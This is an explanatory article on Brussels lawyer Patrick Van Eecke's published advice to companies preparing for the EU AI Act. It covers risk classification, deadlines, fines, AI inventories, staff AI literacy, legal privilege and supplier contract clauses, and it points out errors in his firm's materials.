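# Patrick Van Eecke's advice to companies on preparing for the EU AI Act

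## Patrick Van Eecke and the EU AI Act

Patrick Van Eecke is a technology lawyer in Brussels and a partner at the American law firm Cooley, where he co-chairs the global cyber, data and privacy practice. Since 2024 he and his colleagues have used posts, webinars, articles and press comments to advise companies on how to prepare for the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start later, in stages. Much of the advice is therefore about what a company should do first and how long it can leave the rest.

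### Career and clients

Van Eecke's early work was on electronic signatures. He spent eleven years working with the centre for law and IT at KU Leuven, where their legal status was one of his subjects, the IT trade magazine Computable reported when he moved to Cooley. He joined the law firm DLA Piper in 2003 and stayed for about seventeen years. Since 2004 he has also been a professor at the University of Antwerp, where he teaches information and communications law.

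Van Eecke has more than 30 years of experience, according to Cooley. His clients range from startups to multinationals in technology, life sciences, communications, entertainment and retail, and he has also consulted for the European Commission and national governments. Legal 500, which ranks law firms, describes the Brussels practice he leads as particularly sought after by life sciences and technology companies.

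Only one of the fifteen past matters in his Cooley profile is labelled AI. In that matter, he advised a European financial company on introducing an AI-based digital assistant for its customers. His work on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is probably the better guide to his AI Act advice. He helped more than 200 organisations prepare for the GDPR, first comparing what they did with what the law required (a gap analysis), then drafting the policies and contracts to close the gaps. His advice on the AI Act follows much the same order.

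### The Act as a company meets it

The law covers AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. What a company has to do about a given system depends mostly on its use. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, explains the Act as four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, the prohibited practices. Social scoring is one. Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools is another, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose.
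- High risk. Recruitment and loan decisions are typical. These uses are legal, but under the Act's strictest regime.
- Limited risk. Chatbots and systems that generate content fall here, and the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated material (the transparency duties of Article 50).
- Minimal risk. Spam filters and video games are the usual examples, and they carry almost no duties under the Act.

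The levels overlap more than a list suggests. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and owe the transparency duties too. Van Eecke and Regenhardt, in *AI Talks*, the slides of their April 2025 webinar, drew this as a decision tree in which one branch ends with both sets of rules. (Bartholomäus Regenhardt is an associate in Cooley's Brussels office and Van Eecke's most frequent co-author on the Act.)

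A system can be high-risk in two ways, each of which had its own deadline. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission explains that in both cases the developer must show before sale that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer must also run a quality management system and report serious incidents.

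The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Cooley's summary of the April webinar distinguishes these models from AI systems, giving GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system built on it. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", its supplier must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

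The Cooley material is too broad on this point. Cooley's July 2024 post and the April 2025 slides present the duties on risk management, incidents and model evaluation as applying to general-purpose models in general. A company with a smaller model would think it had to do more than the law requires.

Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. The bank's duties are lighter than the developer's, but it still has to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and inform staff and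 applicants. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers also have duties, and one company can hold different roles for different systems.

Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it, which is why Cooley aimed its webinars partly at American companies. The Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research before a product reaches the market.

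The fines are the part that Van Eecke's team puts near the front of its presentations. Article 99, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, has three ceilings, and for most companies the higher of the two figures counts:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
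| Wrong or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

In the top tier, the percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a group with €2 billion in sales could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum, which is €700,000 for a company with €10 million in sales. National authorities or courts impose these fines. The Commission can separately fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, but according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

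Van Eecke and his co-authors gave the lowest percentage as 1.5% in July 2024. The correct figure is 1%, though the Commission's own question-and-answer page has the same error.

### The timetable of 2024

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the application dates as the EU adopted them:

| Date | What began, or was due to begin |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty (staff must know enough to use AI with an understanding of its risks) and the bans on prohibited practices |
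| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, the system of supervising authorities, and penalties other than the Commission's fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest: the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, the transparency duties, and the Commission's fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | The high-risk rules for products under Annex I |

The AI Omnibus, which is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), later moved some of these dates, above all those for high-risk systems.

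For six months in 2025, the Act's bans applied but no authority could fine anyone for breaking them. Van Eecke and Regenhardt told their April audience not to treat this as a grace period because, in the Commission's view, people harmed by a prohibited practice could already ask a national court for an injunction. For general-purpose models, the gap between duties and penalties lasted a year, from August 2025 to August 2026.

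Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the Act only if its design changed significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design did not change. General-purpose models released before August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What he has published

Four sets of texts carry most of the advice.

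- In July 2024, days after the Act appeared in the Official Journal, Cooley published an introductory post by Van Eecke and five colleagues. It covered the risk levels, the Act's reach, the fines and the dates, and promised a series on how to prepare.
- In 2025 the firm ran three webinars for founders, in-house lawyers and compliance staff. The first, which Cooley's *AI Talks* page announced for 30 January, dealt with AI literacy and prohibited practices. Van Eecke and Regenhardt presented the second in April, on the first months of compliance and the coming code of practice for general-purpose models. Van Eecke did not present the third, on 31 July: Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt (2025), in *AI Talks*, took companies through the rules due two days later.
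- In December 2025 the legal news service Law360 ran an article on the Commission's plan to amend the Act. In it Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*, went through the changes and closed with practical steps. Jack Eastwood is an associate at Cooley. The firm had covered the same ground in an alert of 24 November, Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).
- In July 2026 Van Eecke and Regenhardt wrote Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a post on the amended law with a table of old and new deadlines.

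Journalists have also sought his comments since before the Act was final. He gave the earliest, recorded in Cooley's *From DMA to AI Act* (2024), to Law.com International in March 2024, on regulatory risk for technology companies. He has since spoken to the Financial Times, Politico and Axios, and by late 2025 he was openly critical of the law. Cooley's notices of these comments are only a sentence or two long, with a short quotation at most, so they are better evidence of his opinions than of his reasons.

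### How far to rely on these texts

These materials are general information from Cooley, a firm that sells compliance advice. Cooley attaches a notice to its web pages saying that the content is not legal advice, may be out of date, and may count as attorney advertising. In its webinar announcements, the firm also promotes its services and calls itself a market leader in this work.

That interest shows in what Van Eecke emphasizes. In July 2024, he and his colleagues expected that "almost every single organization developing, deploying or using AI systems" would need to comply. The Commission says that most AI systems carry no additional legal obligations. Both statements are defensible because the AI literacy duty applied to providers and deployers regardless of their systems' risk level, but a company that read only the first would probably overestimate the work ahead. However, Van Eecke's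 advice did not always favor selling compliance work. In December 2025, according to Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025), he cautioned in Politico that compliance work done at that point could be wasted if the rules changed.

The written summary of the April 2025 webinar needs to be read more carefully than the other sources. According to a note at the end, Cooley generated it with AI from the transcript and had a lawyer review it. The review was not very thorough. The summary says the February 2025 rules ban "certain high-risk AI practices", although high-risk systems are by definition legal, and its timeline omits August 2027. The slides are a better record of what Van Eecke and Regenhardt presented.

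The slides contain errors, two of which could mislead a company about its deadline. The timeline puts regulated products in Annex III, with a date of 2 August 2027, but those products belong to Annex I. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, and its original date was 2 August 2026, so an employer who looked up its recruitment software by annex number could have planned a year late. The slides also limit the 2030 deadline for public authorities to systems on the market before 2 August 2024. The cut-off is 2 August 2026 in the text of Article 111 reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The third webinar's slides repeat both errors. The April slides also make a harmless error, dating the first two drafts of the code of practice to November 2023 and February 2024, before the EU had adopted the Act that provides for it.

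The 2030 date is also a problem in the July 2026 post, where the table shows it as a new deadline for public-authority systems, moved from 2026. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists 2 August 2030 among the original Act's deadlines, so the date was not an extension, at least for systems already on the market.

Nearly all these texts have several authors, so readers can rarely tell Van Eecke's own advice from the team's. The texts also contain very little data. In April 2025, he and Regenhardt reported that "many companies" had started training staff and checking their systems for prohibited practices, but they gave no number. Their impression presumably came from the firm's clients and contacts, who are more likely than most companies to have started early.

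## 2024 to early 2025: listing AI systems and classifying them by risk

In July 2024, Van Eecke and his colleagues told companies that the Act would probably apply to them. Later that year he, Enrique Gallego Capdevila and Yasmin Roland wrote a follow-up for Cooley's website on how a company could check. They set out three steps:

1. Identify the AI systems and general-purpose models that the company develops, has others develop for it, or uses.
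2. Determine the company's role for each one (provider, deployer, importer, distributor).
3. If the company is outside the EU, assess whether the system or model has a link with the EU that brings it under the Act.

They left the risk class of each system to a later post. A company's duties depend on the system, its use and the company's role, so a company cannot work out its duties until it has listed its AI systems.

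### What goes into the inventory

The 2024 post has no template for this list, the AI inventory. Van Eecke and Regenhardt told their April 2025 audience to assess products for customers as well as internal tools, including any third-party AI built into either. Beyond that, the content of an entry follows from the decisions the company has to make later:

| What to record | What it decides |
| --- | --- |
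| How the software produces its outputs | Whether it is an AI system at all |
| Who developed it, for whom, and whose name it carries | Provider or deployer |
| Where the supplier and users are, and where people use the output | The link with the EU |
| The supplier's stated purpose and the company's actual use | Prohibited, high-risk or neither |
| The personal data it uses, and how much its output counts in decisions | Social scoring and the high-risk exemption |
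| Whether it talks to people or generates content | Transparency duties |
| Any fine-tuning, and the licence of the underlying model | Whether the company is a model provider |
| When it first went on the market or into use | Transitional rules |

Under the high-risk rules, a system's purpose is the one given in the provider's own documentation, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A company should therefore keep that documentation with the system's entry. In December 2025, Van Eecke and Eastwood advised businesses to preserve the evidence for their self-assessments and the reasoning behind their risk ratings.

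Little of this advice is unique to Van Eecke. Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025), a checklist from another American law firm, follows nearly the same order: map the systems and models, determine the company's role for each, check whether the Act applies, classify by risk, revise contracts, and set up governance. Its first three steps match Van Eecke's three, except that the third also covers exemptions and dates. Two firms are a small sample, but the Act's structure leaves little room for a different order.

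Orrick gives more practical advice on making the list. It suggests going department by department to find less visible uses of AI, and warns that free online tools count if staff use them for work. It also recommends making the process documented and repeatable, since the company will have to do it again.

### Roles and the link with the EU

The 2024 post is most useful on roles, with examples for each:

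- An American developer that offers its new system in the EU is a provider.
- A company in France that uses AI for its own logistics is a deployer.
- A Spanish company that puts an American system on the Spanish market under the American developer's name is an importer.
- A Danish sales company that supplies systems it did not develop is a distributor.
- A carmaker that builds AI driver assistance into its new cars is a product manufacturer.

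The AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if it supplies an AI system there or if the system's output is used there. A recruiter in New York who uses AI to rank candidates for a client in Paris would probably be covered because the client uses the output in the EU, even if the software runs only in New York.

The post's table wrongly combines these two links for providers. It lists use of the output in the EU as a condition even for a provider that sells there, whereas under Article 2 putting the system on the EU market is enough. (The list above the table is correct.) The table also classes companies that pass on general-purpose models as distributors. Orrick's lawyers write that only providers have duties for models, so a reseller that relied on the Cooley table could expect duties it does not have.

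Open-source software belongs in the inventory too. The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to the transparency duties, and a company has to classify them to know whether the exemption applies.

### What counts as an AI system

Companies often had trouble with this question in early 2025, Van Eecke and Regenhardt reported. The definition in Article 3(1) has seven elements. An AI system:

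1. is machine-based;
2. operates with some degree of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers, meaning that it works out from its input how to produce a result;
6. produces predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs;
7. can affect its surroundings, physical or virtual, through those outputs.

The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect. It formally adopted them in July as the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

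Most elements of the definition exclude very little software. Almost all software runs on a machine and has an objective, and adaptiveness is optional. A system that needs a person to type in the input is still autonomous enough if it produces the output by itself. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore usually depends on inference. A system meets this element if its developers used machine learning or techniques that reason from encoded knowledge, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did.

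The Commission gives four groups of software that fall outside the definition, and Van Eecke and Regenhardt put all four on a slide:

- Software that improves or speeds up established optimisation methods, such as a system that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing. A database filter is one example, and a dashboard that shows sales without recommending how to improve them is another.
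- Classical heuristics, meaning fixed rules of thumb. The example is a chess program that evaluates positions by formula and has learned nothing from data.
- Simple predictions, such as a forecast that always gives the historical average price.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. The Commission includes search methods among the knowledge-based AI techniques, but it excludes the chess program, which works by searching through moves. Its passage on optimisation mentions linear and logistic regression, but is about systems that accelerate or approximate such methods. A hasty reader could miss this and conclude that any score based on regression, including a credit score, is exempt.

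ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, published *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) the day after the guidelines came out. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the law firm Reed Smith called them helpful but said they did not give companies enough of the practical "grip" they need. Another law firm, White & Case, argued in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the concepts behind the definition are broad enough to cover simple rule-based decision trees, and arguably auto-correct. The Commission would disagree about some of these examples, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

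On the slide about excluded software, Van Eecke and Regenhardt added "AI washing" with a question mark. Cooley's written summary of the webinar explains the term as labelling products as AI for marketing purposes when they don't deserve the label. A company therefore can't rely on a supplier's "AI-powered" label, or the lack of one, when deciding what belongs in its inventory. Mistaking an AI system for ordinary software is the more serious error because the company could miss a high-risk use, whereas listing ordinary software as AI only wastes some effort. In doubtful cases, it is probably safer to keep the item on the list and note the doubt.

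### Prohibited practices

Classification starts with the bans, because no amount of compliance work makes a banned use legal. In early 2025, Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila listed the eight original prohibitions for Cooley:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV for facial recognition databases;
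- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement.

The EU added to the list of bans in 2026. Several of these bans have conditions and exceptions. The Commission's guidelines on them, also non-binding and from February 2025, are 140 pages long. Van Eecke and Regenhardt picked out examples that an ordinary company might recognise.

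An employer may not use emotion recognition during recruitment, or use a system that infers from gestures, a frown or a missing smile that an employee is sad or angry towards customers. But an employer may use AI devices to measure anxiety in staff who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, because there is an exception for medical and safety purposes.

Both of their examples of social scoring involve private companies rather than governments. In one, a credit agency uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether someone should get a housing loan. In the other, an insurer obtains spending data from a bank and uses it to set a life insurance premium, although the data has nothing to do with eligibility for the insurance.

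An ordinary credit score differs from the first example in the data it uses, though both systems could run on the same software. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page of draft examples, a score based on payment behaviour and income, used for consumer credit or a mortgage, is high-risk and therefore legal. An inventory entry needs more than "credit scoring" to distinguish the two systems.

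### High-risk uses

If a system is not prohibited, the company checks whether it is high-risk under Annex I or Annex III. Annex III systems have a way out. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
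- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The provider assesses whether a system is exempt, must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and must show it to the authorities on request. A deployer that buys a supposedly exempt system should probably ask for the assessment too.

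The European Commission's *Employment* page gives draft examples of which recruitment tools might count as high-risk. A tool that scores and ranks job candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A tool that schedules interviews is exempt, as is one that only organises CV information into a searchable database. An assistant that answers new employees' questions is outside the recruitment category.

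Companies did not have these examples in 2024 or 2025. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines, but the draft only came out on 19 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

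Van Eecke has published little advice on how to decide whether an AI system is high-risk. The 2024 post deferred the subject. The early 2025 post moves from the prohibitions to a general recommendation to review and mitigate risks. The April 2025 slides have a box labelled "High-Risk AI System?" but no test for deciding. Even the July 2026 post for Cooley mentions Article 6(3) only in connection with registering exempt systems, and gives one example, the narrow procedural task.

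The missing guidelines only partly explain this. The four conditions were in the Act from the start, and WilmerHale, a competitor, had already published a post on the subject in July 2024, *What Are High-Risk AI Systems*. Cooley's clients presumably got more detail in private. A company that relied on the public texts would have known that its recruitment software might be high-risk, but not how to decide whether it was.

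### Transparency duties and the decision tree

The last check is whether a system falls under the transparency duties of Article 50. The provider of a chatbot has to build in a notice that users are dealing with AI. The text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* makes an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. Deployers have their own duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

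Van Eecke and Regenhardt's decision tree puts these duties together with the transparency rules for models and high-risk systems. In words, it works like this:

1. Decide whether the item is an AI system or a general-purpose model. For a model, apply the transparency duties of Article 53. For a system, go on.
2. Decide whether the system is high-risk.
3. In either case, decide whether Article 50 covers the use.
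   - High-risk and covered: apply Article 50 and also Article 13, under which the provider gives deployers the information they need to use the system properly.
   - High-risk and not covered: apply only the high-risk transparency rules.
   - Not high-risk but covered: apply Article 50.
   - Neither: no transparency rules apply.

The decision tree is useful but incomplete. It has no branch for prohibited practices and does not distinguish providers from deployers, whose duties differ. The AI literacy duty still applied to systems that ended at "no transparency rules." A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model must follow both sides of the first branch.

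### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Most companies that build on a general-purpose model use somebody else's, and some fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. In April 2025, Van Eecke and Regenhardt could only say that such a company "may become" the provider of a new model. At the third webinar, on 31 July, Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt presented a threshold from guidelines the Commission had since issued. A company becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

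For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses one third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. (The slides wrongly define the unit as operations per second, which is a measure of speed. The thresholds count total operations.)

The fallback can be much stricter than the real threshold. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and was not classed as having systemic risk, the real threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, while the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²², or fifty times lower. A company planning a large fine-tuning run therefore has good reason to ask the supplier how much compute the original model used.

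Few companies will cross the threshold, and the slides describe such cases as exceptional. Writing instructions for a model or connecting it to company documents involves no training, so it cannot cross the threshold. A company that does cross it has duties only for its modification. It must document its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. Whether or not a company crosses the threshold, the rules for AI systems still apply to the product it builds.

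A company also becomes a model's provider, even without fine-tuning it, if the developer's licence terms clearly exclude use in the EU and the company builds the model into a system there anyway.

### An illustration: a French bank

An imaginary French bank has three items on its list. It bought a tool that screens and ranks CVs. It built a customer chatbot on another firm's model, without fine-tuning, and runs it under its own name. It also has a forecast that only averages past prices. The bank is established in the EU, so it can skip the third step.

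| Item | Status | The bank's role | Risk class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV-screening tool | AI system | Deployer | High-risk (Annex III, employment) |
| Customer chatbot | AI system built on a general-purpose model | Provider of the system, and also its deployer; not provider of the model | Limited risk: transparency duties |
| Price forecast | Not an AI system, according to the Commission's guidelines | None | None |

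The exemption does not cover the CV tool, because the tool evaluates applicants and influences who gets hired. The bank stays a deployer unless it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it or otherwise takes on the provider's role.

The bank has to make sure that customers know they are talking to AI and that the chatbot's text carries machine-readable marks. It will probably depend on the model's supplier for the marks. The chatbot's risk class could change if the bank used it differently. In the Commission's draft examples, an assistant that explains the terms on a credit application is not high-risk. If the bank let the chatbot assess whether customers were creditworthy, the chatbot would be high-risk, and the bank would have the duties of a high-risk provider.

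The forecast should stay in the inventory with a note explaining why it is exempt. If an analyst at the bank later replaced the average with a trained model, the forecast would probably become an AI system, most likely a minimal-risk one, with the bank as its provider.

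## 2025: staff training, internal governance and supplier contracts

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 was the first part of the Act to require action from almost every company that provides or uses AI. From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The Act does not define "sufficient". According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers, a company should consider what these people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

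At a webinar on 20 February 2025, a Commission representative said that staff need suitable training even for an off-the-shelf customer service chatbot or a tool that drafts marketing scripts, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) argues that people who only supervise an AI system need training more than others, because they cannot oversee a system they do not understand.

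### Advice on training

In their early 2025 post for Cooley, written after the first webinar, Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila told companies to:

- assess how much their staff and users already know;
- look for ideas in the Commission's repository of company practices;
- consider joining the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme for companies that pledge to start applying the Act's principles early;
- keep the training up to date and document it.

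They gave no criteria for deciding whether to join the Pact. They also described the Article 4 training duty too broadly. It covers only people acting on the company's behalf, such as contractors, but they extended it to "any other users who are interacting with AI systems", which would require a shop to train the customers who use its chatbot.

The repository listed practices that Pact members had described in a survey. Van Eecke and Regenhardt went through the version of 28 March 2025 in their April webinar. That version included firm-wide training plans, videos, podcasts, handouts and advanced courses for technical staff, and it showed whether each company had fully introduced, partly introduced or only planned its practice.

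Each time Van Eecke's team recommended the repository, they warned that copying one of its practices does not prove compliance. A company that copied another's programme would still have to show that it suited its own staff and systems. A short video might be enough for office staff who use a writing assistant, but probably not for recruiters who rely on a tool that ranks candidates.

One of the April slides was titled "Help, how to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy in practice?", and the only answer on the slides that followed was the repository. Orrick's September 2024 checklist was more specific, listing basic training for everyone and role-specific training for people more closely involved with AI. Companies that spoke at the Commission's February webinar used the same combination.

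The Commission's representative also encouraged companies to document training, but said that staff did not need formal certificates. A useful record would probably show who took which course, which AI systems it covered, and why the company thought the training was enough.

### Whether a breach of Article 4 can be punished

Van Eecke and Regenhardt put this question on a slide in April 2025 without a written answer, and Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt did the same in July.

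As Cabral (2025) pointed out on the blog EU Law Analysis, the Act itself sets no fine for breaching the AI literacy duty, because the fines in Article 99(3) to (5) do not cover it. Supervising authorities could still use other powers, and member states could create their own penalties under Article 99(1), so whether a company can be fined depends on the country.

The start date for enforcement was also unclear. In February, the Commission's representative expected enforcement to begin in August 2025. In May, the Commission gave the date as 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025). The Commission did not say whether authorities could then penalise failures dating back to February 2025. People harmed because a company had not trained its staff could already try to sue, the National Law Review reported, but the Commission's representative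 thought success would probably depend on how serious the harm was.

A company that neglected training in 2025 therefore took a fairly small legal risk under Article 4 alone. Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila wrote that early compliance would help companies avoid "significant penalties", which was true of the prohibited practices but not obviously of AI literacy. The better argument for training was that staff who did not know the bans could break them. In July 2026 the EU relaxed the duty, so companies must support AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

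### Who runs the work

Van Eecke has published much less on internal governance than on the law. The early 2025 post has a short list of practices for a company's compliance strategy. Besides steps on scope, roles, risks and training, the list includes consulting lawyers and monitoring new rules and guidelines.

Cooley's written summary of the April webinar adds that deciding what counts as an AI system "requires multidisciplinary input" and that companies with EU operations or customers need "cross-functional compliance efforts". Neither phrase is in the slides. Because Cooley generated the summary with AI, the wording may not be the speakers' own.

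The advice is sensible in any case. For a recruitment tool, an engineer can explain how the software produces its scores and a lawyer can say whether the use is high-risk, but only the recruiters know how much they rely on those scores.

These texts do not cover who should be in charge, who can approve or stop a new AI system, how often the company should review its inventory, or what the board needs to know. The Act doesn't settle most of these questions either. It requires a deployer to have a competent person oversee a high-risk system, but it has no general equivalent of the data protection officer that the GDPR requires in some organisations.

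Orrick's 2024 advice started with this problem. The first step was to name the team responsible for AI governance, with people from the legal, compliance, IT, engineering and product departments. "AI champions" in other departments would be the first point of contact for new policies and tools. The team would then write a governance framework, usually starting with a policy on responsible use. Training was the third step and the inventory only the fourth.

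Orrick departed from this order in its November 2025 checklist, which put the governance framework last. The earlier order seems better for a large company, where nobody will complete an inventory unless they are assigned to do it. A small company can probably complete the inventory first and then decide how much governance it needs.

Passador (2025), in a Stanford working paper on the Act and corporate governance, divides the work by role. Board secretaries bring AI into the board's procedures and make sure directors understand the risks. Compliance officers handle risk management, impact assessments and reports to regulators, while in-house lawyers negotiate contracts and deal with liability. For a large company, this could fill part of the gap in Van Eecke's advice, but a startup may have nobody in these roles.

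### Documents and legal privilege

Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila warned that regulators can demand a company's AI risk assessments and compliance documents. Legal privilege, which protects lawyer-client communications from disclosure, can keep "certain internal communications" from regulators, so the authors advised companies to consult lawyers about keeping their compliance strategies privileged. One takeaway from the April webinar was to consider EU privilege rules when documenting.

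The warning is useful, but it omits the most important detail, which is that legal privilege under EU law does not cover communications with a company's own lawyers. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010). During a competition investigation in 2003, Commission officials found two emails between a managing director and Akzo Nobel's competition law coordinator, who belonged to the Dutch bar but worked in the company's legal department.

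The Court ruled that privilege did not protect the emails. Under its earlier case law, privilege applied only if the communication concerned the client's rights of defence and the lawyer was independent, meaning not employed by the client. The Court reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends economically on the employer and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, even when bound by the profession's ethical rules.

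The Court has since relaxed the first condition. White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI* explains that, after a later tax case, privilege covers legal advice in any field. The advice must still come from an outside lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Internal notes can qualify if they only report such a lawyer's advice, as can documents the company prepared exclusively to obtain it.

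This probably carries over to the AI Act, but no source here identifies a court ruling on the point. In an April 2024 article on the Commission's investigative powers, Orrick wrote that the EU privilege rules "likely apply" outside competition law because they derive from the Charter of Fundamental Rights. White & Case's account of the later case law strengthens that conclusion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs its proceedings against model providers, has no clause on privilege.

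The rule on in-house lawyers could also change. Broadcom is challenging the Commission's demand to see advice from its in-house lawyers in the United States, where privilege generally protects such advice. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GCs to defend legal privilege before CJEU* (2026).

For most companies, however, the main concern is national authorities rather than the Commission. Investigations by these authorities may follow national privilege rules, which vary by country. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Commentary on EU Legal Professional Privilege* reports a count of five countries, including Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands, that protect some in-house advice in national competition cases. A Belgian company might therefore be able to withhold an in-house legal memo from a national authority but not from the Commission. Whether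 it could do so in an AI Act case would depend on Belgian law.

Privilege is also hard to reconcile with the advice to document everything. A company cannot keep a document secret if it shows it to a regulator as proof of compliance, and it must produce, on request, the records that the Act requires. The practical solution is to keep two sets of documents. The inventory, training records and required assessments should be factual and ready to show. Questions such as "is our current system illegal?" should go to an outside lawyer qualified in the EEA.

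This advice benefits firms like Cooley, but the case law supports it. Advice to an American company from its usual outside lawyers in the US would not qualify for this protection unless they were also qualified in the EEA. White & Case warns that pasting privileged advice into a consumer AI tool may end the protection, and that a chatbot's own legal advice is unlikely to be protected.

### Model clauses for buying AI

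A company that buys an AI system depends on its supplier for much of the information it needs. In a 2025 post for Cooley, Van Eecke and Gallego Capdevila recommended a set of model contract clauses as a starting point.

The Public Buyers Community, a European Commission platform for public purchasers, first published the clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are a working document, not the Commission's official position, and using them is voluntary. By contrast, a company that relies on the GDPR's standard contractual clauses to send personal data abroad must adopt them essentially unchanged.

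Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the versions:

| Subject | Light version | Full version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, corrective action | Yes | Yes |
| Rights over data sets | Yes | Yes, with more detail |
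| Quality management system | No | Yes |
| Conformity assessment before delivery | No | Yes |
| AI register and detailed audit provisions | No | Yes |

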